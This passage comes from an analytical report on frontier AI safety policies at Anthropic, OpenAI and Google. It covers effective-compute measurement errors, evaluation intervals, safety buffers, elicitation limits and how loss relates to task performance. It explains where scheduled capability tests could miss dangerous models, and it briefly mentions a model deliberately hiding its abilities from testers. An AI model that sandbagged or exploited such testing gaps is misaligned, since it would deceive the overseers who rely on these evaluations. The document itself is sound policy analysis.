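The conversion magnifies errors because g is small. To turn reducible loss into compute, a developer has to raise it to the power −1/g, which is about −6.5 with the original constants and −5.6 with the refitted ones. The reducible loss also shrinks as models improve, so a fixed error in nats matters more and more:

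| Reducible loss | Removed by a 4x step (original / refit) | Overestimate of compute if the loss reading is 0.01 nats too low (original / refit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 nats | 0.135 / 0.153 nats | 10% / 8% |
| 0.4 nats | 0.077 / 0.088 nats | 18% / 15% |
| 0.2 nats | 0.039 / 0.044 nats | 39% / 33% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.019 / 0.022 nats | 98% / 81% |

Under the refitted formula, a well-balanced run gets within 0.2 nats of the floor at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and within 0.1 nats at about 7 × 10²⁴. Somewhere in that range, an error of 0.01 nats stops being minor and becomes about half as large as the step the company wants to detect.

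An error this large is much more likely to come from the baseline curve than from measuring the new model, whose loss a developer can average over many millions of tokens. The new models of most interest are better than anything the baseline recipe has produced, so the developer has to extend the curve beyond the baseline runs. Published tests of such extrapolations commonly found average errors between 0.3% and 1.3%, or roughly 0.005 to 0.03 nats at a loss of 2 nats. A company could check the curve by training a model with the old recipe at the new scale, but it would spend millions of dollars on an inferior model.

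The calculated increase in effective compute also depends on the estimated loss floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants put the floor at 1.693 nats. With those constants, when loss drops from 2.017 to 1.973 nats, as in the example, the reducible loss falls from 0.324 to 0.280 and effective compute rises by a factor of only 2.6. The same two measurements would therefore trigger a 4x rule under the refit but not under the original fit. The refit is more reliable, but even its floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats. Lowering or raising the floor by that amount, with the exponent held fixed, changes the calculated increase from 4x to 3.3x or 5.3x, although in a real fit changes in the other constants would offset part of this.

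Loss readings taken partway through a run also tend to underestimate a model's final effective compute. Anthropic promised that while it lacked the required security for one model, it would not train another with "1x or more" of that model's effective compute, and that it would monitor models during pretraining to check. But an unfinished model has a higher loss than it will have once the developer lowers the learning rate, by around 0.09 nats in Luo and colleagues' experiment. If the same gap applied to a model that will finish 0.2 nats above the floor, its loss before the learning rate fell would suggest only about an eighth of its final effective compute, so a developer could pass the limit without noticing. A developer can correct for this by comparing the model with a baseline run at the same stage of its schedule, but not by reading the unfinished model's loss off a curve fitted to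 finished runs.

### Changing the test text, the tokenizer or the data

The conversion assumes that both models are evaluated on the same text. Training loss can substitute for held-out loss within a single run on fresh data, but not when comparing successive generations, because if a company changes the training data, the two training losses are averages over different texts.

Even with a fixed test set, the result depends on what the set contains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that perplexity, the exponential of loss, is always relative to a dataset. Suppose half the test set is code and half is science, each has 0.2 nats of reducible loss, and the refitted exponent applies to both. A new model improves on code as much as a 4x increase in compute would allow and doesn't improve on science at all. The average reducible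 loss falls to 0.178 nats, and the company calculates a 1.9x increase in effective compute. If the dangerous ability depends on code, that is about half the increase that matters. Anthropic's plan to weight the datasets by their relevance to its thresholds was sensible, but someone still has to choose the weights, and measuring each domain separately would be safer than using a single average.

Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can produce far larger errors than any described so far. If a new tokenizer's tokens are 10% longer on average, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before will have a loss of 2.2 nats per token instead of 2.0, because each token covers more text. This would look like a collapse in effective compute on the old curve. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters fixes the problem, because neither depends on the tokenizer.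 A tokenizer that improves prediction will then show up as a gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.68x for the gain from better tokenizers, though they consider the estimate highly uncertain.

The exponent, g, can change with the tokenizer and the data. It was 0.093 in Gundlach and colleagues' runs. An earlier study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data had found 0.092 to 0.106, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154 came from a different tokenizer and dataset. A 19% fall in reducible loss means a 4x increase in compute if g is 0.154, but nearly 10x if it is 0.093. A company must therefore fit its own curve on its own test text, and an outsider who knows only the company's losses can't calculate its effective compute.

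A better data mix does bring real gains, but it is the hardest of these changes to judge. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison that found most historical web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, while the makers of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the move from GPT-2's model design to OLMo-2's with the move from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They found that better data contributed more than better models, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

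Loss on a fixed test set can misstate such gains in either direction. If a developer adds training text from the same kind of source as the test set, the loss falls partly because the model has learned the style of that source. If the developer instead replaces ordinary web pages with textbooks and research papers, the model may improve at a relevant ability, such as answering science questions, while its loss on web pages rises and its measured effective compute falls. This is a good reason for Anthropic's switch from general loss to performance on relevant tasks, but the switch gives up some of the regularity that made loss attractive.

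### Gains that grow with scale

So far, this section has treated a better training method as a fixed multiplier on compute. If a new method halves the compute a small model needs, it should also halve the compute a large one needs. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the whole line sideways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, but acknowledges that new methods might change the line's slope instead. They would then save a larger share of compute at some levels of capability than at others.

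Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The gap widened because the Transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute.

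Most other innovations fit the usual assumption. Gundlach and colleagues built a Transformer without the later improvements to normalisation, activation functions, positional encoding and learning-rate schedules, and its exponent was nearly the same as the modern version's. Most of the individual gains were below 2x, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM gives 21.7x, but the measured combined gain was 7.9x.

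When slopes differ, effective compute is no longer a fixed multiple of physical compute. If the old recipe has exponent g₁ and the new one g₂, setting their reducible losses equal gives

effective compute = constant × (physical compute)^(g₂/g₁)

If the exponents are equal, this reduces to the usual fixed multiplier. If g₂ is larger, training the new recipe with more compute raises the multiplier, even without any new inventions.

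The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts (a layout that uses only part of the network for each token), each trained with more compute than the last. The algorithmic multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer. They estimate that physical compute grows 4.1x a year, so effective compute grows 6.7x a year by the first baseline and 4.1x by the second. For the same series of models, a company that tested at every 4x increase in effective compute would have to test about every nine months by the first baseline and about every twelve by the second.

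Both baselines are valid, but a recent one is more useful for a safety rule. The rule should compare a new model with the last one the company tested, and the two will usually share most of their design. A fixed baseline differs more from current practice every year, and using it requires extrapolating its curve further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is therefore an improvement on the 2023 definition.

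*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards the case against a single multiplier as conclusive. It illustrates the alternative with an extreme model in which better algorithms improve capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them. "Conclusive" seems too strong for evidence from such small networks. Gundlach and colleagues themselves warn that few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and that better tuning at each size might narrow the gap. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume a method's measured gain on small models will be the same on a large one.

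### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the improvement in performance over several years, subtracting what extra compute should have produced, and attributing the remainder to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, and their method has the same weakness. The remainder also includes everything the analyst failed to measure, including better data.

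The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate for image classification is similar, with compute halving every 9 months, but its interval is even wider.

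| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classification | 2.5x (1.4x–8x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Performance of modern models across benchmarks | About 6x |
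| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability, post-training included, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x |

The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the analysis takes the models that reached it with the least training compute and fits a line through them over time. The line measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls, including the contribution of post-training. This is useful to a government worried about how soon smaller developers can match a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which addresses that problem, quotes the full range of 3x to 60x. The 60x figure is a poor guide to how fast the strongest models advance, because a developer catching up can use methods, and sometimes model outputs,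 that did not exist when the leader trained its model.

Estimates that agree closely can be just as misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Two are for the efficiency of training, but the third is for the efficiency of running a finished model, which improved largely because developers trained small models to imitate large ones.

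The main estimate for pretraining, Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that it may be about ten times too high, because the models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction gives a total of 3,360x at 2023 levels of compute, but under 100x for small models. They attribute 88% of the 3,360x, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. Most of the reconstruction is extrapolated from very small networks, and it leaves out tokenizers and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that better data may account for most of the progress and that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates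 nearly tenfold.

A company can decide whether a test is due by measuring its own models' loss. It needs these rates only to plan ahead or to write a rate into its policy, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic cites Ho and colleagues' work for the 2.8x in that calculation. Replacing 2.8x with the ends of their confidence interval, while keeping the other two factors the same, changes the average from 35x a year to between 23x and 80x. The threshold is the square of the average, so Anthropic's "~1000x" could be as low as 500x or as high as 6,400x.

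## Evaluation intervals and safety buffers

Companies that could measure effective compute still had to choose two numbers: the evaluation interval, which is how much effective compute may grow between rounds of tests, and the safety buffer, which is the distance between the point where the tests give a warning and the capability threshold. A larger buffer allows a longer interval. If the warning comes just below the threshold, even a small increase in effective compute may take a model past it before the next round.

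### The original rules

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed the models it had at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Abilities that appeared only after extra post-training also counted, if that training cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

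Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a 6x buffer, meaning the tests should give warning by the time a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Before each run, the company would forecast the new model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts would inform executives and the board but would not be binding.

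The policy included a sample test for autonomy, with five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic said the 50% mark implemented the buffer, but it didn't explain why a model that passes half the tasks should be 6x away from the threshold. The 6x was a design goal, because nobody could have measured that distance in 2023, when no model had reached the threshold.

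OpenAI promised in December 2023 to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It required the safeguards for "high" or "critical" risk if it forecast that a model would reach that level, rather than setting a buffer in effective compute.

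Google wrote in 2024 that it was aiming to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to give warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold. Google planned to have its safety framework in place by early 2025.

### What an alarm would trigger

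Anthropic gave the most detailed instructions. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate, with a different response to each finding:

- If the alarm had come too early, with a buffer larger than 6x and the model nowhere near the next level, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
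- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

The policy also said that if a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

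OpenAI had separate rules for releasing a model and for developing it further. At "high" risk, it would tighten security and hold back release until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium". At "critical" risk, it would stop developing the model, except for safety work, until safeguards had reduced the risk to "high". An internal advisory group would make recommendations, treating a pause as a last resort. The chief executive would decide, and the board could overrule him.

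OpenAI gave a hypothetical example of how forecasts could affect its decisions. Its staff discover a better way of prompting, and new scaling estimates suggest that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model, although no test has yet found that level of ability. Neither Anthropic nor Google promised to stop a training run because of a forecast.

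Google would write a response plan after an alarm. If its safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or else adopt "additional protocols" such as more precise tests, so an alarm didn't have to stop training.

### Six assumptions

The rules resemble one another partly because METR had a hand in them. According to the Federation of American Scientists in *Scaling AI Safely*, METR (then called ARC Evals) helped Anthropic write its policy, and OpenAI's framework has a similar structure to METR's outline. Google thanked METR for its expertise. None of the companies set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but regular tests can keep a company from training a model past a threshold unprepared only if all of the following are true:

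1. The company can foresee and measure the growth of effective compute during a run.
2. Dangerous abilities rise with effective compute.
3. The rise within one evaluation interval is smaller than the buffer.
4. Gains from other sources, such as new tools or fine-tuning methods, stay within known limits.
5. The tests bring out what the model can do.
6. Training stops in time.

The argument also requires the starting model to be safely below the threshold. Anthropic reported that earlier tests had found a model similar to Claude 2 strictly below ASL-3, but it saw a real risk that the next generation would reach that level and said it was unclear how much scaling that would take. The essay *We're Not Ready* also argues that it is hard to rule out danger from a modest scale-up or from better post-training. If so, a negative test result was weak evidence that the models of the time were still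 6x away from a threshold.

Only experiments on task performance can settle how models' dangerous abilities grow and how much new tools and fine-tuning add to them. But even if these abilities grew perfectly smoothly, the rules would leave little room for error.

### The buffer arithmetic

Let T be the effective compute at which a model reaches the capability threshold. With a 6x buffer, the alarm goes off at T/6 or earlier. If a company tests a model with effective compute c and the alarm does not go off, then c is below T/6. Under Anthropic's rule, the next test is due at 4c, which is below 4T/6, or two-thirds of T. Effective compute can therefore grow by at least a further factor of 1.5 after that test is due before the model might reach the threshold.

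Training continues during the test, so this factor also limits how long the test can take. If the chips run at a constant speed and the recipe doesn't change, effective compute grows in proportion to time. A run that took 24 days to reach 4c will reach 6c on day 36, which gives the testers 12 days to fine-tune the model, run the tests and interpret the results. In general, they have half as long as the run had taken when the test began.

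For a buffer B and an interval k, the room left when the next test is due is B/k:

| Rule | Interval | Buffer | Growth left when the next test is due | Time for the test, relative to training so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 6x | 1.5x | Half |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 6x | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |
| A 2x interval with Anthropic's buffer | 2x | 6x | 3x | Twice |

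Anthropic mentioned a 2x interval as an option for higher safety levels, where the risks would be greater. With the same buffer, the shorter interval would double the room for error.

Google's numbers leave no margin, because a model just below the alarm at one test may have reached the threshold by the time the next test begins. Google could prevent this by halting development at the 6x mark until the results arrived, but it doesn't commit to doing so in its framework. Its tests might also raise the alarm before 6x, which was only the latest acceptable point, but Google couldn't rely on an extra margin of unknown size.

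Both Anthropic and Google also treated compute and fine-tuning as separate triggers, although a model can gain from both at once. Suppose a model just below Google's alarm grows 5x in effective compute and also receives two months of better fine-tuning. Neither change alone would require a new test, but together they may push the model past the threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, the spare factor of 1.5 would have to cover the gain from fine-tuning.

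The same 1.5x factor has to cover everything else that can go wrong, and the effects multiply together. If a test takes a quarter as long as the training so far, training compute grows 1.25x in the meantime, which leaves only 1.2x for new tools, better prompts and measurement errors. Even if the test took no time, an unrecorded gain above 1.5x would break the guarantee. Anthropic later estimated informally that post-training adds 3x a year, or about 1.3x in three months. That alone would cut the time available for the test in the example from 12 days to about three.

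### Measuring growth during a run

A developer can calculate when a run will reach a given amount of physical compute, but it has to estimate effective compute, and small errors in loss can cause large errors in that estimate.

In the earlier worked example, a loss reading 0.01 nats too high would make a true increase of 5.8x look like 4x, which would use up almost all of Anthropic's safety buffer. A company can protect itself by testing earlier. If it tests when measured growth reaches 3x, the same error would put true growth at about 4.3x, leaving a buffer of 1.4x. This is therefore one of the easier of the six assumptions to satisfy, provided the company knows roughly how large its errors are.

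If a company makes a large jump between generations in a single training run, it has to do most of the required tests on an unfinished model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions outside estimates in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that OpenAI's rule could require as many as eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though perhaps closer to four. He doubts that OpenAI would carry out even four, each with a pause in training. Eight doublings are a 256x increase and four are a 16x increase. Anthropic's 4x rule would require four rounds for the larger increase and two for the smaller, and Google's 6x rule would require three and one.

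### Testing half-trained models

Anthropic recognised that a half-trained model may perform worse than expected for its compute, because some of the slow and expensive fine-tuning hasn't happened yet and performance may not rise steadily with compute during a run. The company promised to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining difference. It also considered making the tests easier for these models and, at higher safety levels, fully fine-tuning them. OpenAI promised to periodically test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) but didn't explain how it would interpret the results.

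The learning rate adds to the difficulty, because a model's loss just before the rate falls may correspond to only an eighth of its final effective compute. If its abilities lag as much as its loss, the model could stay below the alarm threshold at a late checkpoint and then improve by more than the 6x buffer before the run ends. The estimate of an eighth is based on Luo and colleagues' experiment, which used small models and a single large cut in the learning rate, so the effect in a frontier run may be quite different. Nothing in the three policies indicates that the companies had measured it.

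A company could reduce this risk by copying the unfinished model, lowering the learning rate on the copy, and fine-tuning and testing it. The copy would behave much more like a finished model of the same size and training length. This takes extra compute and time, and the testers may have only days. Anthropic's policy allowed a quick multiple-choice test first, with more thorough tests only if the model did well. The quick test saves time, but it can miss a dangerous model whose knowledge doesn't show up before fine-tuning.

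The simplest remedy is to stop training while the tests run, so that effective compute doesn't grow and the testers can take as long as they need. But pausing would leave very expensive chips idle or force the company to find other work for them, which is presumably why Anthropic designed its buffer to let training continue.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Weak elicitation also reduces the buffer. If testers elicit only the ability that a model with a third of the effective compute would show under ideal testing, the alarm goes off at T/2 instead of T/6. A model that doesn't trigger it at one test can then reach 2T by the next. A shortfall of more than 1.5x is enough to break Anthropic's guarantee.

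Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, thought this problem was solvable. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), which discusses responsible scaling policies (RSPs), he distinguished tests of what a model could do if it tried from tests of what it would try to do. He argued that fine-tuning and careful engineering make the first kind reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to make the second kind reliable. He thought tests of ability would be enough for models too weak to threaten human control.

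One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* called this an overstatement. If the main danger is misuse, the testers' methods have to be as effective as anything other people come up with later, and testing a model with the best current methods doesn't establish that. Mowshowitz similarly argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything that users across the internet eventually will. He concluded that companies should set their thresholds lower to allow for this.

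Hubinger replied to the commenters that unreliable tests were a serious concern, but that the problem should be solvable for tests of ability. He was probably right about refusals. Anthropic expected that 1% of the training cost would almost certainly be enough to fine-tune them away, so its own testers could remove them too. But the ASL-3 definition covered only the best techniques known at the time of the test, and a thief who copied the weights could apply better ones a year later. Anthropic acknowledged part of this risk in its security plans. Its rule that one success in ten tries counts as a pass also left some margin for better techniques, though nobody had shown how much.

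Fine-tuning may also fail if a model deliberately hides what it can do. Anthropic raised this possibility for ASL-4, the level after next, and thought accurate tests for it might be hard to develop.

### Stopping in time

A test protects people only if the company acts on the result. Anthropic's rule was the firmest of the three because an alarm led to a pause whenever the safeguards were missing. But the company could resume training if it decided that the alarm had been too conservative. To justify that, it would have to estimate how far its model was from a threshold no model had ever reached, while the delay was costing it money. As a check, the policy required Anthropic to amend its published document, with the board's approval, before it resumed training.

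Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's rule would stop development too late, because a company that stops only when a model reaches "critical" has already created a critical-risk model. He wanted OpenAI to halt as soon as further development might plausibly reach that level. OpenAI's rule partly meets this objection, since a forecast of critical risk is enough to stop development, and OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which a run is stopped months ahead. But this means OpenAI relies on a forecast where Anthropic's policy uses a buffer, and OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4 report that some abilities are hard to predict. If the forecast fails, the remaining warning is a "high" rating, which Mowshowitz thought was too close to "critical" in several areas.

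Good numbers also can't help if the threshold is in the wrong place. If it is too high, a company could test at every doubling, stop exactly when its rules required, and still have built something too dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews companies' safety policies, praised the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* in a post, then mostly withdrew the praise because he thought its thresholds might be too high.

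Another writer thought Stein-Perlman was too hard on OpenAI and too easy on Anthropic, which had not yet defined ASL-4. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had at least acknowledged the gap. That reflected well on Anthropic's honesty, but a company can't calculate a buffer below a threshold it hasn't defined. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, so the gap would not become urgent until it was about to train one.

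### The wider debate, 2023–2024

Hubinger wrote his defence in response to campaigners who wanted a general pause in AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that a policy like Anthropic's states that condition in advance. Under such a policy, a company stops when tests find a dangerous ability and resumes when it has the right safeguards. He also argued that companies would more readily accept limits on future models than on the ones they were already selling, and that governments could later turn the voluntary rules into law.

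He also thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities a company tested for, because most of them should be highly correlated, and researchers could check whether they were. OpenAI, however, had rated each area separately because abilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

Correlation alone would not be enough for the buffer to work, because two abilities can rise together across a series of models and still become dangerous at very different amounts of compute. Suppose a company tests only for biological weapons, and its alarm goes off at T/6. By the next test, the model may have reached two-thirds of T. If it becomes dangerous in cyberattacks before that point, the company can miss the danger. Testing one ability in place of another is therefore safe only if the untested one needs at least two-thirds as much effective compute as the tested one to become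 dangerous, so OpenAI's separate ratings were the more cautious choice.

Some commenters worried about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. One argued that a company should need strong evidence that there were no unknown catastrophic problems, in addition to passing tests for every known one. Hubinger agreed that this mattered and pointed to a future kind of test that would require developers to understand a model well enough to know if something was wrong with it. He acknowledged that such tests didn't exist yet, and that his account of how things could go well depended on someone inventing them.

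A more sympathetic commenter summed up Anthropic's approach as "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity". Mowshowitz focused on continuity, arguing that all three companies assumed abilities grow smoothly with compute, and that they depended more on this being true when the gaps between tests were larger. He praised OpenAI's 2x interval and thought Google's 6x was "at best pushing it". He welcomed the tests every three months but saw no reason to expect calendar-based checks to catch problems reliably.

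The policies partly address the risk that an ability emerges between tests. Anthropic had said that higher safety levels might warrant a 2x interval, and it had a procedure for a model that overshot its threshold. With tests every 2x instead of every 4x, a company can miss an ability only if it rises from below the alarm to beyond the threshold within a factor of 2, rather than 4. But this takes twice as many tests, and no interval protects against a truly sudden jump. The overshoot procedure begins only after the company has trained a model beyond the threshold, which it wanted to avoid.

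Stein-Perlman mainly criticized Google for promising very little. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), he pointed out that the framework often uses "aim" and never "commit". It lists possible safeguards but doesn't tie any of them to particular test results. He found the details of the testing plan reasonable, but thought Google deserved little credit for a plan it hadn't promised to follow.

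A senior member of DeepMind's staff replied that the company preferred to try the framework out first, because the science was young and best practice would change. The company was already testing for dangerous abilities without a formal commitment, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. This is a fair defence of a first version, and testing matters more than a promise to test. But outsiders can't hold a company to something it only aims to do. Revisions also don't always make policies stricter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

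Early in 2025, a commenter returned to Hubinger's essay and found it mostly reasonable, but thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies. The commenter doubted that a company would voluntarily pause for as long as it took to reach a reasonable level of safety, but thought regulation, preferably international, might achieve this. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step in his plan. The commenter agreed that the essay had stressed regulation, but doubted that lasting rules would arrive soon enough, at least for American companies.

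## Whether task performance follows loss

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scheduled their tests by effective compute because they assumed that dangerous abilities rise with it. A company that tracks effective compute through loss also assumes that models with similar loss have similar abilities. Otherwise, a new model could match the last tested one in loss and still be much more dangerous. To forecast a danger before it appears, as the staff do in OpenAI's hypothetical example, a developer must also predict a stronger model's score from the scores of weaker ones. On ordinary benchmarks, researchers have found that models with equal loss usually have similar abilities as long as the training data stay the same, but forecasts of individual scores have a much more mixed record.

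### How an average can hide a skill

Ganguli and colleagues call any one task a "tiny slice" of everything a model might output, which is why a skill such as three-digit addition can improve sharply while average loss barely changes. They also cite Gopher. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, and the full model with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. Those sizes are almost fifty-fold apart, so the comparison can't show how sudden the gain was. Their other example compares models closer in size. In a series of Google models that write short programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over two orders of magnitude of model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

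The same fall in average loss can also reflect very different patterns of improvement across tokens. In the earlier worked example, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowered the loss by 0.044 nats. That drop could come from a slight improvement on every token, or from an improvement of 4.4 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the rest.

A model's loss on the correct answers to a task is more informative about its performance than its pretraining loss. The model gives a correct answer the probability e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, explain that ℓ differs from pretraining loss because losses vary from document to document, and because ℓ may also depend on factors such as model size if the training text contained nothing like the question. So the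 definition of loss does not guarantee that a lower pretraining loss brings a particular ability. If abilities do improve as pretraining loss falls, it is probably because training on varied text improves many skills at once, and only experiments can show to what extent this happens.

One recent experiment suggests that averaging loss over tokens discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy earlier in training. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. The network can also fit more complicated trends than a logistic curve, so token-level losses may account for only part of the improvement.

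### Models with equal loss

Du and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether equal loss means equal ability. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks in English and Chinese, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and math word problems. For each task, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, showed the same pattern, as did most of the results they read off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models.

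This is good support for using loss to compare models. On these tasks, a small model after long training and a large one after short training performed equally well if they had the same loss. But the experiment also shows why task performance can be hard to forecast. On four of the 12 tasks (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart, and word problems in both languages), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to improve. The 28 additional models all stayed close to chance on these four tasks, so a developer extrapolating from those models alone would have predicted no improvement.

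Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that only the data has to stay fixed. Models with equal loss had equal abilities even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer. In a small check of their own, Lourie and colleagues compared two Transformer designs with 4 to 134 million parameters and found that both followed the same curve of accuracy against loss on several easy tasks. Models that small can do very little, so the check adds only modest support.

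Task performance does not reliably follow loss when the training data changes, because models trained on different mixtures of text can have the same average loss but different skills. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares a series of models trained on web pages, code and mathematics with another trained on C4, the collection of web pages mentioned earlier. The C4 models improved with scale on general questions much as the others did, but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. They might well have had lower loss than the others on a test set of web pages.

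The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another large text collection, RedPajama. At any given loss on C4 text, the two groups did equally well on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. With loss measured on programming languages instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag, even at a worse loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data seemed better.

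Developers routinely revise their training data between model generations. Equal loss is therefore a less reliable sign of equal task performance when comparing a new model with its predecessor, as a rule like Anthropic's requires, than when comparing checkpoints of one run. Anthropic's later plan to track performance on relevant datasets would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Task performance can also improve without a fall in loss when the data stay the same. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) found models with equal pretraining loss that performed differently on other tasks. Some kept improving on those tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and models trained by standard algorithms did better than models trained adversarially. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many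 different settings of the weights give the same loss, and that ordinary training tends to move towards the settings that transfer better.

That seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that size made no difference at a given loss, but the two studies looked at different conditions. Liu and colleagues saw the largest differences when loss was already close to the lowest achievable value, whereas the loss of Du and colleagues' models was still falling. Neither study shows how close to that value a frontier model's loss would have to be before its ability could rise without its loss falling. If that happened, a 4x rule based on pretraining loss would never trigger another test, and the company would have to rely on its three-monthly tests to detect the improvement.

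### Two-step prediction

To forecast a score, many researchers first predict a loss and then convert it into a score. The first step uses a scaling law like the Chinchilla formula. For the second, the researcher records the loss and score of many small models and checkpoints and fits a curve through them. A common choice is an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off near 100%:

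accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score for guessing and b + a is the highest achievable score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and b + a, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there.

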